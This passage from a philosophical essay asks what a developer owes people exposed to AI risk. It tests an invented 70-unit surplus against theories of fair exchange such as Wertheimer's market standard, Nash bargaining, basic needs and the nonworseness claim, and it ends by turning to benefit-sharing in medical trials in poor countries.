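Both of these markets have only one party on one side, whereas Wertheimer's has many buyers and many sellers, but having many of both doesn't settle the division either. Suppose there are five identical developers and four identical communities, and each community can accept one project. One developer will miss out, so it will offer nearly the whole surplus to avoid that, and the others will have to match it. Each community gains almost 70. If two more communities join, one of the six will miss out, and every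 community's gain falls towards 0. The developer's original gain of 50 is far too large by the standard of the market with four communities and less than it could have had in the market with six. Wertheimer's theory doesn't determine how many communities to imagine, just as it didn't determine how many employers there should be for each garment worker.

The other conditions rule out some deals within this range. Both sides must be informed, so a developer may not persuade people that their expected loss is 2 units when its own research suggests 10. But this condition can't require knowledge that nobody has. Ferguson gives the example of a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying $100, which its owner sells for $45. The sale is fair if neither side knows the result, but unfair if the seller knows the ticket has lost. Both sides must also be unpressured, so a developer may not pay one town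 less than others because that town is in a crisis. This condition wouldn't help if all the communities were poor, just as it didn't make corn cheaper in Dunkirk.

If a catastrophe could kill people everywhere, one community can't give permission for the rest, so the developer would need permission from all of them. The exposed communities then couldn't undercut each other, but each could block the project. Any one of ten communities could demand almost all of the 70 units, and they can't all have it. Wertheimer introduced the competitive market to remove this kind of power over the other side, and treating humanity as a single seller would bring it back.

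A developer might prefer to look at the existing market for dangerous jobs. Employers there need to pay only enough extra to attract the last worker they need, who may gain very little by taking the job. By analogy, the exposed would be owed only slightly more than the 10 units they lose by bearing the risk, and they already receive 30. But people who take dangerous jobs often mind the danger less than others do, and they can quit. The exposed include people who mind the danger a great deal and who, like the owner of the horse, might reasonably refuse to sell at the going rate.

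## Other standards for a fair division

In the invented AI project, an imagined market could give the exposed people almost none or almost all of the 70-unit surplus, depending on how many developers and communities took part. Other standards of fairness don't involve a market. Some are based on how the two sides split the gain, and others on what people need or who made the gain possible.

### Equal division

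Some nineteenth-century reformers thought people should exchange equal amounts of labour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes one of them, Stephen Pearl Andrews, who wrote that anyone who gives more labour than they get back becomes to that extent "the slave or subject of the other". But an hour of surgery and an hour of sweeping are hard to measure in the same unit. Exchanging things of equal value doesn't work either, because people usually trade when they value the goods differently, as the buyer and seller of the used television did. The remaining option is to divide the surplus equally.

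Suppose an employer gains $10 an hour from someone's work and pays $3, and the worker needs $2 to survive. The surplus is $8, of which the worker gets $1. An equal division would raise the wage to $6. In the AI project, an equal division would give each party 35 units and require a transfer of 15.

That figure is based on counting the exposed as a single party. If they are 990 people and the developer has 10 owners, an equal share per person is 0.07 units. The exposed would then be entitled to 69.3 units in total, and the transfer would rise from 15 to 49.3. The principle of equality doesn't specify whether shares should be equal between parties or between people.

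The case of the desert hiker who pays a trader $1,000 for water raises a bigger problem. In the encyclopedia's example, staying alive is worth $1 million to the hiker, and the water is worth almost nothing to the trader. The hiker therefore gains $999,000, or 99.9% of the surplus, and the trader gains $1,000. Yet most people would say that the trader is exploiting the hiker. If fairness meant an equal division, the fair price would be $500,000, and the hiker would be taking too much by paying only $1,000.

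The hiker, like the overcharged patient, is the one with the grievance despite getting most of the surplus. Taking most of the surplus is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for exploitation, so a developer can't rebut a charge of exploitation by showing that users get more than 90% of the value of its chatbots. Ferguson also objects that theories that equate exploitation with unfair transactions imply that it is almost everywhere.

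Mikhail Valdman's *A Theory of Wrongful Exploitation* (2009) better explains what the trader does wrong. Valdman argues that we have a duty not to extract excessive benefits from people who cannot reasonably refuse our offers. Malmqvist and Szigeti (2025) contrast this kind of case with a desert café that sells water to thirsty hikers for about what other customers pay. The hikers may need the water just as badly, but the café doesn't exploit them, because its profit isn't excessive. People exposed to AI risk usually can't refuse it, so they meet one of Valdman's conditions, but it is still an open question whether the developer's 50 units are excessive.

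An unequal division may still matter in combination with other factors. Ferguson, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *What exploitation is*, asked over 2,000 people which dealings they considered exploitative. Unequal gains and unequal power each affected their judgments, and the two together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. This result fits the hiker case, where people react to the trader's power as well as to the money, though people's opinions can't settle what exploitation is.

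### The Nash bargaining solution

In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed that two rational bargainers would agree on the deal that makes the product of their gains as large as possible. Each side's gain is how much better off it is than it would be with no agreement.

If the developer transfers *t* units to the exposed, the product is

(20 + *t*) × (50 − *t*)

| Transfer | Gain of the exposed | Gain of the developer | Product |
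|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 30 | 40 | 1,200 |
| 15 | 35 | 35 | 1,225 |
| 20 | 40 | 30 | 1,200 |
| 30 | 50 | 20 | 1,000 |

The equal split maximizes the product of the two gains because they always add up to 70. If one side gets 35 + *d*, the other gets 35 − *d*, and the product is 1,225 − *d*², which is largest when *d* is zero. This assumes utilities are linear, meaning each extra unit is worth as much to a side as the one before.

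Nash showed that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. It leaves no possible gain unused, gives the same answer whatever scale is used to measure each side's utility, treats bargainers in identical positions identically, and gives the same answer if options the bargainers wouldn't have chosen are removed. The political philosopher Brian Barry also defended the rule, arguing that each side would reject an arbitrator who seemed likely to give it less than it could get by bargaining directly, so an arbitrator acceptable to both would come close to Nash's solution.

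But an arbitrator whom both sides accept isn't necessarily fair. Suppose the exposed are poor, so the first few units matter much more to them than later ones. If a gain of *x* units is worth √*x* to them, while the developer still values every unit equally, the solution maximises √*x* × (70 − *x*). The exposed then get about 23.3 units, and the transfer falls from 15 to 3.3. They get less because they are more anxious to avoid getting nothing. Negotiations could plausibly go this way, but that anxiety is a strange reason for giving poor people less.

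Nash's solution also takes the starting point as given. In the encyclopedia's example, a seller will accept $100 or more for a phone and a buyer will pay up to $200, so the price is $150 if utilities are linear. Suppose the seller will accept so little only because a burglar has robbed their hotel room and they need cash immediately. With more time, they could have sold the phone for as much as $1,000. The solution is still $150, because the burglary affects the calculation only by lowering the price the seller will accept.

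In the AI project, the starting point depends on whether the exposed can block the project. If they can, both sides get nothing without an agreement, and the solution is 35 each. If the developer can go ahead anyway, the exposed get 20 and the developer gets 50 without an agreement. Those amounts already use up the whole surplus, so the solution is no transfer. The second case applies to a developer that doesn't need the public's permission, and the division that its power produces would be fair under Nash's rule.

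Ferguson proposed a correction in *The Paradox of Exploitation*. On this account, one side exploits the other only if an unrectified violation of property rights weakened the other's bargaining position and so gave it a worse deal. The exploiter must also benefit from that weakness and know about it. For the phone, we would ask what price the seller could have got without the burglary. For AI, we would have to decide whether imposing a risk without permission violates anyone's rights, which we can't determine from the bargaining model.

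Correcting for all past injustice is harder than correcting for one burglary. Snyder (2008), in *Needs Exploitation*, considers asking employers to pay what their workers could have demanded in a just world. Employers would have to work out the effects of colonialism, farm subsidies and the oppression of women on each worker's prospects. Even if they could, the resulting wage might be so high that they would hire nobody.

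A fair deal also does not have to match Nash's solution. If two people could have gained 50 each but waste some of the gains and get 40 each, they have been irrational, but neither has treated the other unfairly.

### Basic needs

Ruth Sample and Snyder think a fair deal should leave people with enough to meet their basic needs. Both start from respect for persons, but Snyder says more about what an employer owes. Snyder thinks everyone has a general duty to help people in need but can largely choose whom to help and when. An employer who profits from particular workers loses some of that freedom. Snyder imagines a billionaire who lives in luxury while using high local unemployment to keep wages very low. In Snyder's view, the billionaire must give up as much of the gain as reasonably possible until those workers reach a decent minimum.

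What an employer can reasonably be expected to provide depends partly on how much the workers rely on that employer. Someone who pays a neighbour's child to wash a car doesn't have to provide a pension. While their workers lack necessities, employers may keep enough to live well, but not luxuriously. A factory owner who would go bankrupt by paying a living wage may pay less, but should still look for cheaper ways to help, such as subsidised food or evening classes.

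The standard gives no single answer for the AI project, because the numbers don't show how poor the exposed people are. If all of them can already meet their basic needs, the developer owes no transfer. If it would take another 8 units to bring the poorest up to the minimum, the developer owes at most 8. If it would take 60, the developer's whole gain of 50 wouldn't be enough.

Snyder's own version may require even less. Most people exposed to AI risk don't rely on a developer for food or housing the way full-time workers rely on their wages. A developer could also argue, like the factory owner, that its competitors would overtake it if it gave more away. And if thousands of small shareholders own the company, many of them will be well below the threshold of luxury. Snyder replies to this last point that the largest shareholders and the directors tend to receive the most money and have the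 most influence, so they can't use the small investors as an excuse.

The encyclopedia's objections apply to the needs standard more generally. A rich person who has everything they need might still get an unfairly low price for their yacht. Snyder has a similar case that suggests the opposite, in which a tycoon sells a painting to a billionaire at a bargain price without bothering to have it valued. This doesn't seem like exploitation, at least not of the kind that happens in sweatshops. But the tycoon was merely careless, and the captain of Locke's distressed ship could be just as rich and still have a complaint about the £5,000 anchor.

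Needs are also hard to turn into a price. If someone buys an apple from a poor stallholder, should the price cover the stallholder's needs for a day or for a year? The answer depends on how many other apples the stallholder sells, and so partly on how long they choose to work.

Ferguson's *Exploitation and Disadvantage* (2015) raises a further objection about moral hazard, the temptation to take risks when someone else will bear part of the loss. If the better-off side must limit its advantage however the other side came to be in need, people can gamble and expect others to cover some of their losses. They would then be exploiting a duty meant to prevent exploitation. One possible reply is to exclude needs that people are responsible for. The objection has little force against most of the public, who did nothing to bring AI risk on themselves. It would have more force against a government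 that neglected its own precautions because it expected developers to pay for any damage.

Need may be a better guide to how serious exploitation is than to whether it has happened. An unfair price does more harm to someone who can't afford food than to someone selling a yacht.

### Claims to a share of new technology

*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) gives five arguments that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, whether or not they helped to create it. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, which develops AI. The paper introduces its claim with two cases. In the seventeenth century, the Chamberlen family of London invented obstetric forceps, which could save mothers and babies in difficult births, but kept the design secret for more than three generations to protect their business. Volvo let other carmakers use its three-point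 seat belt without paying royalties.

The argument from human rights starts with Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which includes a right to share in the benefits of science. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh rely mainly on a narrower set of rights to things like food, health and education. If a technology is the best feasible way to provide these, people who lack them have a claim on whoever controls it. This can justify a strong claim for the very poor, but like Snyder's standard, it supports no further claim once their needs are met. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also accept that AI may not yet be necessary to meet most of these needs.

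Their argument from beneficence has no such limit. If developers can do an enormous amount of good while giving up little, they ought to do it. Developers might answer that frontier AI is extremely expensive to build, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that the cost is small compared with the possible gains. In the AI project, however, a transfer leaves the surplus at 70 units, so it does more good than harm only if a unit is worth more to the recipients than to the developer. That is very likely if the recipients are poor, but less clear if they are comfortably off. A developer that fails in this duty may be selfish without exploiting anyone, since the duty would also apply to a rich company that had imposed no risk.

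Another argument concerns the circumstances of birth. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a high-income country. Nobody chooses where they are born, so Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that luckier people should help to make life fairer, and that sharing technology is an effective way to do it. The argument doesn't depend on who caused the inequality. Critics may agree that the inequality is unfair but deny that people who didn't cause it have a duty to correct it. The argument also supports giving the most to people with the worst prospects, and little to someone who was born rich and bears the same AI risk.

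The "global tree of knowledge" argument bases fair division on contribution. AI depends on centuries of mathematics and science, and on the present work of teachers, miners and taxpayers. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that companies that profit from this shared effort should give something back. Developers actively collect and process public knowledge on an industrial scale, so they aren't covered by the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick's view that people don't have to pay for benefits they receive passively from a public good.

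Furendal (2024) makes a related argument about training data in *Collective ownership of AI*, treating the data as a commons. Thomas Paine thought that people who took land into private ownership owed compensation to everyone else, and proposed paying it as a grant at age 21. Furendal suggests that developers similarly owe the public compensation for using the "digital commons". Paying people individually for their data would bring most of them very little, since most users of existing services that help people sell their data can earn only $5 to $15 a month.

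One objection is that copying a web page, unlike fencing off a field, leaves it there for others to use. Furendal replies that developers took the data when it was unusually cheap and plentiful, and that generative AI now threatens the publishers who produced much of it. If so, later users have lost something, but probably less than farmers shut out of a field. Furendal concludes that the argument supports fair compensation but doesn't by itself require any change in who owns the companies.

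Contribution doesn't determine how much compensation would be fair, either. The project needs both the developer and the inherited knowledge, so all 70 units could be credited to either one. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that people who contribute more may deserve more, which could favour the developer. It is also hard to see what a young child on a remote island has contributed. They answer that nobody can trace every contribution, so the best practical course is to make sure that everyone benefits.

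Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's last argument is that the world economy is a system of cooperation under enforced rules that most people can't escape. Such rules have to be just, and they think many are not, including trade rules that protect industries in rich countries at the expense of poorer ones. Technology companies benefit from this system and have the power to reduce its unfair effects, so they share responsibility for doing so. This argument gives people a claim if the rules have treated them unfairly, but much of that claim is against governments, and it would weaken if the rules improved.

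Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reject only the idea that inventors may keep all the benefits. They don't say what share anyone should get, and they allow that ordinary sales can sometimes spread the benefits widely enough. In the AI project, the people exposed to the risk already receive 30 of the 100 units, so the developer might say it has done what Gabriel and Kasirzadeh ask.

But each person has their own claim. If all 30 units went to customers in rich countries, a fisherman elsewhere who got nothing would still have a complaint, and giving the same customers 15 more units wouldn't resolve it. Nor would access to a chatbot if the fisherman had no internet connection, because the claim is to an actual benefit, not just an opportunity. The developer might be able to meet the claim by spreading the 30 units more widely, without giving up any of its own 50.

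All five arguments would apply to a harmless invention like the seat belt. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh list exposure to risk as a further possible reason for compensation but don't develop it.

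## Can exploiting people be worse than leaving them alone?

Whichever standard of fairness people choose, the developer in the invented AI project can reply that it could have built nothing. The people exposed to the risk would then have gained nothing instead of 20 units. If they couldn't have complained about that, how can they complain about a project that left them better off?

Wertheimer called this defence the nonworseness claim. According to the claim, making a deal can't be morally worse than refusing to deal, however unfair the terms, if the accused side had a right not to deal at all, both sides gain, both consent, and the deal harms nobody else. Wertheimer has an imagined defendant conclude that "it can't be seriously wrong for me to engage in an unfair transaction". Wertheimer himself rejected the claim, as Faraci (2019) notes in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*.

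Kates (2022) illustrates the claim's appeal in *Sweatshops, Exploitation, and the Nonworseness Claim* with two invented electronics companies. One makes its products in Chinese sweatshops, and people condemn it for paying so little. The other uses automated factories in California, and people praise it, although it does nothing for poor workers in China. The economist Joan Robinson drew the same contrast in 1962 when she wrote of "the misery of not being exploited at all".

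As an argument for letting the first company carry on, the claim works like this:

1. The company may refuse to hire the workers.
2. Hiring them on unfair terms benefits both sides, the workers consent, and no outsider suffers.
3. Making a deal of that kind is not morally worse than making no deal.
4. An act that is no worse than a permissible act is itself permissible.
5. So the company may hire the workers on unfair terms.

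Critics have attacked all four premises, and each attack has a price.

### A tow at two prices

A sailor's engine fails beside an island. The island has a shelter and a ferry comes in the morning, so without help the sailor would have a cold night and lose a day's pay, but is in no danger. The skipper of a passing boat could tow the sailor home at a cost of $60 in fuel and time. Other boats in the bay charge $100 for a similar tow, and the sailor would pay up to $1,000.

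| | Sailor's gain | Skipper's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sail past | $0 | $0 |
| Tow for $900 | $100 | $840 |
| Tow for $100 | $900 | $40 |

With so little at stake, it would be unfriendly but permissible for the skipper to sail past. Suppose first that the skipper works for a company that charges $900 for every tow and allows no discounts. The skipper can offer a tow at that price or leave the sailor on the island. The company's price may be disgraceful, but the skipper seems to do nothing wrong by offering the tow, because there is no other way to help.

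Now suppose the skipper owns the boat and can charge any price. Most people would say that charging $900 is wrong. But the sailor's position hasn't changed, since they still pay $900, get home and end up $100 better off than if they had stayed on the island. The only difference is that the skipper could have done the same job for $100.

Parfit (1996) defended the general idea that whether one choice is worse than another can depend on whether a third is possible. In one of his examples, a woman could have a child with a disability. This might be acceptable if the disability were unavoidable, but it would be wrong to choose the disability if she could have the same child without it.

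The nonworseness claim compares the harsh deal only with no deal, so it leaves out the option that seems to make the harsh deal wrong. Its defenders can answer that the sailor would still rather pay $900 than spend the night on the island. A skipper who charges $900 therefore does the sailor more good than one who sails past, and critics have to explain why the first skipper is the one who acts wrongly.

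### Perhaps refusing to deal is wrong too

Muñoz, in *Exploitation and Effective Altruism*, retells the philosopher Joe Horton's case of a stranger who needs $1,000 for an operation to save their sight. Someone with the money offers it in return for 100 days of sweatshop labour, 16 hours a day without breaks, and the stranger would gladly accept. Many people would think it wrong to offer the deal but permissible to keep the money, though Horton denies that keeping it is innocent.

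Horton thinks keeping the money and running the sweatshop are both wrong. The labour is worth far more than $1,000, so the person with the money could shorten the hours, improve the conditions and still break even. Horton holds that it is wrong to let someone suffer a significant harm if you could spare them it without making anyone worse off or violating a moral constraint. On this view, keeping the money is wrong, so one can't excuse the sweatshop by comparing it with keeping the money.

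The tow example gives the same result if the sailor is drowning. The skipper could charge $100 for the rescue and still make $40, so sailing past would be seriously wrong. Nobody would accept "I could have let you drown" as a defence of charging $900.

In *Sweatshops, Structural Injustice, and the Wrong of Exploitation*, Berkey (2019) accepts the claim at the core of many defences of sweatshops, but holds that many of the workers are still wrongfully exploited and that multinational corporations have positive duties to the global poor.

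Zwolinski defends the nonworseness claim, but he can see the attraction of condemning neglect. His blog post *Which is Worse* points out that the puzzle could mean either that exploitation is less bad than people think or that neglect is worse. Most people do very little for the world's poorest workers, so the second conclusion would condemn far more people than just sweatshop owners.

Horton's reply implies that a company that stays in California may be seriously wronging workers it never hired. Many people will find this hard to accept, though it may still be true.

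Muñoz instead objects that a break-even deal may not exist. In Hong Kong, many foreign domestic workers work 15 hours a day, six days a week, and must leave if they can't find a new employer within two weeks of quitting. The government may not know which better terms would leave Hong Kong no worse off, or may be unable to get them adopted, but the arrangement still looks exploitative. Muñoz also notes that some sacrifices, such as donating bone marrow, seem optional even with full compensation. Horton's principle also doesn't cover the sailor on the island, who faces no significant harm, so the $900 tow needs another explanation.

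### Better than a permissible act, but still wrong

A second case from Horton challenges the fourth premise. A building is about to fall on two children. A bystander can save one by holding open a small gap, which would crush both the bystander's arms. Holding open a slightly larger gap would save both children and cause the same injury.

The bystander may do nothing, because nobody has to give up their arms. Saving only one child seems wrong, because it lets the other die for no reason. But saving one is surely no worse than saving none. If all three judgments are right, an act can be wrong even if it is at least as good as a permissible one.

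Adam Bailey had earlier questioned whether an act must be permissible if it is better than a permissible one. According to Barnes (2013) in *Exploitation as a Path to Development*, Bailey objected that the nonworseness claim proves too much. Bailey also argued that consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, should reject the claim because they are committed to doing the most good possible. But that commitment would forbid sailing past as well as charging $900. Faraci replies that few consequentialists today hold so demanding a view.

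Muñoz explains how the three judgments about the children can be consistent. Moral reasons count in favour of an act, whereas a prerogative makes an act easier to justify without making it better. The bystander has strong reasons to save both children, but also has a prerogative to avoid a terrible injury. That prerogative justifies doing nothing but not saving only one child, since the bystander would lose both arms whether they saved one child or both. Muñoz concludes that, similarly, a right not to deal with someone doesn't include a right to exploit them.

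The comparison isn't perfect, because the bystander can save the second child without any further sacrifice, while the skipper loses $800 by charging $100 instead of $900. If people may put their own interests first to some extent, perhaps the skipper may charge the higher price. The natural answer is that the skipper was never entitled to the extra $800, but this relies on a theory of fair prices. Muñoz accepts that something more is needed to explain why nobody has a prerogative to enrich themselves through exploitation.

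### If the skipper won't charge a fair price

A conditional obligation is what someone ought to do given that they won't do the right thing. Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, gives the example of someone who is going to commit murder and can do it brutally or gently. If they won't refrain, they ought to do it gently, but doing so is still wrong.

Horton used a conditional obligation to solve the case of the two children. Anyone willing to lose their arms to save one child ought to save both, and if they won't save both, they ought to save one. On this view, the bystander may do nothing only if they are unwilling to make the sacrifice. Pummer points out that this awkwardly implies that nobody who makes a sacrifice for others ever does more than duty requires, because their willingness to make the sacrifice makes it a duty.

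Pummer thinks the bystander ought to save both children or neither, but that a bystander who isn't going to save both may save one or do nothing. Pummer supports this with a more extreme case. A rescuer can press a button that saves a hundred children but drops the rescuer into burning coals. A second button does the same and also saves another child's foot. It would be wrong to choose the first button over the second for no reason, but it would be absurd to tell a rescuer who won't press the second that they must let all hundred children die.

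By the same reasoning, the skipper ought to charge a fair price or sail past. If the skipper won't charge a fair price, we need not urge them to leave the sailor behind, but charging $900 is still wrong. We must then accept that an act can be wrong and yet permissible if the person won't do something better. That sounds odd, but advice to someone who has already rejected the best option often does.

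In another of Pummer's cases, the bystander gives up both arms to save one child's left arm, when the same sacrifice would also have saved another child's life. Pummer thinks this may show so much disrespect for the second child that doing nothing would be morally better. When the help saves a life, the disrespect doesn't seem enough to make helping worse than doing nothing. If this is right, exploitation is most likely to be worse than neglect when it benefits the other person very little. A tow for $999, which leaves the sailor $1 better off, is a more plausible example than charging an extortionate price to save someone from drowning.

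### Why dealing with someone can create a duty

The third premise, that the harsh deal is no worse than no deal, is the nonworseness claim. Wertheimer's counterexample, quoted in *Which is Worse*, is an exploitative marriage. Someone who is free not to marry their partner proposes, but only on very unfair terms about money, childcare and housework. The partner would still prefer this marriage to none. Wertheimer thought it reasonable to say that marrying on those terms would be worse than not marrying. Zwolinski has some sympathy with the example but suspects that it depends on something special about close relationships, and still accepts the nonworseness claim.

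Zwolinski has also asked why someone who helps a little should have to help more, when people who don't help at all have no such duty. Faraci agrees that such a duty can be bizarre. For example, a rule that nobody has to give to charity, but anyone who gives at all must give 10% of their income, makes no sense if its only purpose is to help people.

Faraci answers that fairness matters separately from helping. An owner who hires a worker creates a benefit with them, rather than simply doing them a favour, and may be keeping too much of that benefit. Likewise, the skipper owes the sailor a fairer price for the tow, though not more help.

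This leads to what Faraci calls the Reasonable View. An owner may decline to hire someone, but may not hire them on unfair terms if fair terms are possible. Outsiders should still avoid driving the owner away if that would leave the worker with nothing. The owner can choose to pay fairly, but outsiders may have no permissible way to make the owner do so. Whether the law should intervene is a separate question.

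Faraci also finds the phrase "morally worse" ambiguous, since it can describe an outcome or an act. A night on the island is a worse outcome than a $900 tow, but it doesn't follow that sailing past is a more wrongful act than charging $900.

The Reasonable View depends on fairness mattering in its own right. Someone who thinks that only welfare and free choice matter can keep the nonworseness claim, and Faraci accepts that no argument will settle the matter for every moral theory. But Faraci shows that a consequentialist could hold the Reasonable View by ranking welfare above fairness when someone has to choose between them, as outsiders do, and fairness above welfare when someone can have both, as the owner can. Faraci admits that this ranking is ad hoc.

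Powell and Zwolinski argue that even if owners have a duty to pay more, workers waive it by taking the job. Faraci compares this to a debtor who owes $100 but offers only $50. If the creditor takes the $50 because they can't get the rest, the debtor still owes the other $50. Kates adds that a worker who gives up a claim to better pay may weaken the position of others who are holding out for it.

### Who has a claim to the gain?

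Kates thinks appeals to the unfairness of low wages beg the question, because defenders of the nonworseness claim believe a wage can be fair if workers accept it and have no better offer. Kates instead starts with an example. Someone who bakes a cake alone may give their neighbour as small a slice as they like. But if one person supplies the oven and ingredients and another does the baking, the cake belongs to both of them. The person with the oven could have chosen another baker, but once they have chosen this one, they can't decide the baker's share alone.

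Kates argues that sweatshop workers are like the second baker. They helped create the surplus, so they have a claim to a share in proportion to their contribution. Other people may be poorer, but they have no claim to this surplus because they did not help produce it.

This explains why a company can owe its workers something it doesn't owe strangers, but it also excludes many standard cases of exploitation. Kates doubts that victims of price gouging have a claim to the goods they buy, since they didn't help produce them. By the same reasoning, the sailor has no claim to a share of the gain from the tow. The $900 price might be wrong for some other reason, but it wouldn't be exploitation.

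People exposed to AI risk could also have trouble showing that they contributed anything. Those whose writing helped to train an AI system did contribute to it, but a person who only bears risk looks more like a customer than a worker. That person could argue that bearing risk is itself a contribution, as it is for an investor or an insurer, because a project that puts people at risk can't go ahead unless somebody bears that risk. But investors and insurers agree to take on a risk in return for payment, so the comparison supports a claim to compensation more clearly than a claim to part of the profit.

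Other values may outweigh even a valid claim. Kates discusses an example of Berkey's in which an employer can hire either a very poor worker on unfair terms or a comfortably off worker on fair terms. Berkey thinks hiring the poor worker may be better. Kates agrees that this is possible, because the duty not to exploit people is not absolute. So exploiting one person could be better than treating someone else fairly, even if it is worse than treating the first person fairly.

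### Ferguson's paradox of exploitation

Ferguson showed that four plausible beliefs about exploitation can't all be true:

- A deal is permissible only if it is fair.
- A deal that benefits both sides, has their consent and harms nobody else is morally better than no deal.
- Permissible acts are morally better than impermissible ones.
- People are ordinarily free not to make such deals.

The owner-skipper's $900 tow is unfair, so it is impermissible, but it is still better than sailing past. If permissible acts are always better than impermissible ones, sailing past must be impermissible too. That contradicts the belief that the skipper was free to sail past. Ferguson called this the paradox of exploitation.

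Each reply to the nonworseness claim involves rejecting or weakening one of these beliefs. Horton denies that people are free not to deal, at least when they could prevent serious harm without any sacrifice. Muñoz denies that permissible acts are always better than impermissible ones. Ferguson weakens the second belief to weak nonworseness, which holds that if any deals of this kind are possible, at least one of them is better than no deal.

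The $100 tow satisfies that condition, so the $900 tow can rank below sailing past. A fair tow is then best, no tow is second, and the $900 tow is worst. If no other deal were possible, the $900 tow would have to be better than sailing past, which fits the case of the skipper who worked for a company. To avoid a new contradiction, Ferguson argues that if any mutually beneficial deal is possible, at least one such deal must be fair. The $900 tow would therefore count as fair if $900 were the only possible price. The employed skipper may be acting fairly in charging that price, but it is hard to believe that the company acted fairly in setting it.

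Another drawback of Ferguson's solution is that it ranks leaving the sailor in the cold above a tow that the sailor wants. Faraci objects that this loses an intuitive part of the original claim, that it is more valuable for someone to receive an unfair benefit than to be left in poverty fairly.

Ferguson kept the third belief because it seems inconsistent to value fairness for making the world better and yet forbid an act that would make the world better still. Faraci replied that acting fairly may matter in itself, not only for its outcomes. Faraci later argued in *Better but Wrong* (2025) that some conflicts between "better" and "permissible" are merely apparent, because they arise only if we accept further theoretical commitments.

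### Why the alternative is so bad

Barnes objects that the nonworseness claim takes people's present situation as its starting point, regardless of how they got there. In one example, a passenger falls off a cruise ship and another offers a life preserver in return for 75% of the first passenger's future earnings. The price is unfair whether the first passenger fell through bad luck or carelessness. But if the second passenger pushed the first, being in the water would hardly be a neutral starting point.

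Like Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, Barnes thinks companies that profit from unjust rules in the world economy share a responsibility to improve those rules. But Barnes also sees some truth in the nonworseness claim and would allow some exploitative arrangements to continue while better terms are unavailable.

This is a good reason to think companies owe poor people more than the claim suggests, but it doesn't show that hiring people on bad terms is worse than not hiring them at all. A company in California that benefits from the same trade rules could have the same responsibility without employing anyone in a poor country.

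According to Kates, Malmqvist replies that voluntary and mutually beneficial deals often harm other people. The nonworseness claim doesn't apply to those deals, so it can't justify them. But this reply depends on the facts of each case and doesn't cover deals that harm nobody else.

### Could developers use the nonworseness claim?

A developer that wants to use this defence first has to show that it was free not to build. If AI could prevent as many deaths as Bostrom's more hopeful figures suggest, a company able to build it safely without losing money might have a duty to do so under Horton's principle, even though nobody blames a supermarket chain for not developing frontier AI. If the risk is too high, the company has a duty not to build, and building would be worse than doing nothing even if the company shared the gains fairly. The defence therefore helps a developer most when its project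 is safe enough to be permissible but not so valuable that refusing would be wrong.

The developer in the invented project could afford an equal split if fairness requires one, so it is more like the skipper who owns the boat than the one who works for a company. A real developer might say that its investors would never agree, but those investors own the company, so they can't use its policy as an excuse.

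Competition is a better excuse, because a developer that gave away much of its income might fall behind rivals that kept theirs. It could instead promise the public part of any very large future profits, although investors would then pay less for its shares. Fairer terms might also mean more safety work or a later launch, which could help its rivals get ahead. If competition ruled out all fairer terms, the developer's position would be closer to the employed skipper's, and the case for calling its project worse than nothing would be much weaker.

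Rivals also affect the no-dealing baseline. Suppose a second boat is close behind the first and would tow the sailor for $100. A sailor who doesn't know this and pays the first skipper $900 is $800 worse off than if the first boat had sailed past. So that deal isn't mutually beneficial, even though it is better for the sailor than a night on the island.

The same comparison can be made for the AI project, using invented figures for what the exposed would gain from a rival's system.

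| If this developer had not built | Gain of the exposed without it | Difference this developer makes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds | 0 | +20 |
| A similar rival builds | 18 | +2 |
| A more careful rival builds | 28 | −8 |

If a more careful rival would otherwise have built the system, the people exposed to its risks are worse off because of this developer, and the nonworseness claim doesn't apply. If a similar rival would have built it, the developer has benefited them, but only by 2 units.

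Every developer could say that its rivals would have built the system anyway. For the developers as a group, the alternative is a world without frontier AI, so together they could claim the whole 20 units. But they could then no longer use competition as an excuse, since together they could offer better terms. Greedy rivals also don't make a harsh deal fair. If the next skipper would charge $950, the first one does the sailor a small favour by charging $900, but could still charge $100.

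Zwolinski limits the defence to companies that profit from an injustice someone else committed, which excludes companies that made the workers vulnerable themselves. If a company helps a government drive farmers off their land and then hires them, it can't defend their wages by pointing out that they have no land. Developers didn't create most of the disease and poverty that AI might relieve, but they do create risks by building it. The defence doesn't cover them if they sell protection from those risks.

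The remaining conditions of the claim are doubtful too. Most of the people exposed to AI risk never consented, and those who bear the risk without sharing in the benefits may be outsiders whom the project harms.

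## Reasonable availability and fair benefits in medical research

Medical researchers have long had to decide what they owe people who take risks mainly for others' benefit. The question is most pressing when a company or government agency from a rich country tests a drug in a poor one. Trials there are often cheaper and faster, partly because many sick people have no other way to get treatment. Even if the drug works, the people who helped test it may never receive it.

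Drugs are often unavailable in the countries that hosted their trials. *Evaluation of Drug Trials in High-, Middle-, and Low-Income Countries* (2021) followed drugs newly approved in the United States and found that only 15% had marketing approval within five years in every country that had hosted their trials. By then, 31% of the host countries had access to the drugs they had helped to test, and access was lowest in Africa. Even where a drug is on sale, many people can't afford it.

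### Three disputed trials

In 1994, a trial in the United States and France showed that the drug zidovudine could greatly reduce the risk that a pregnant woman with HIV would pass the virus to her baby. According to *Administration of Zidovudine During Late Pregnancy and Delivery*, a report by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), women had to take the drug five times a day from as early as the 14th week, receive it intravenously during labour, and give it to their babies for six weeks. Cox notes in *CDC/Thai Vertical Transmission Results Silence Critics* that the treatment cost about $800 per patient. That was far too expensive for most poor countries.

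Researchers therefore tested shorter courses in Africa and Asia, but compared them with a placebo instead of the long course. In Bangkok, 397 women took either zidovudine or a placebo twice a day from the 36th week of pregnancy and every three hours during labour. All received infant formula, because breast milk can transmit HIV. *Short-Course Zidovudine for Perinatal HIV-1 Transmission in Bangkok, Thailand* (1999) reports estimated infection rates among the babies of 9.4% with the drug and 18.9% with the placebo. With about 200 women in each group, that is a difference of roughly 19 infected babies.

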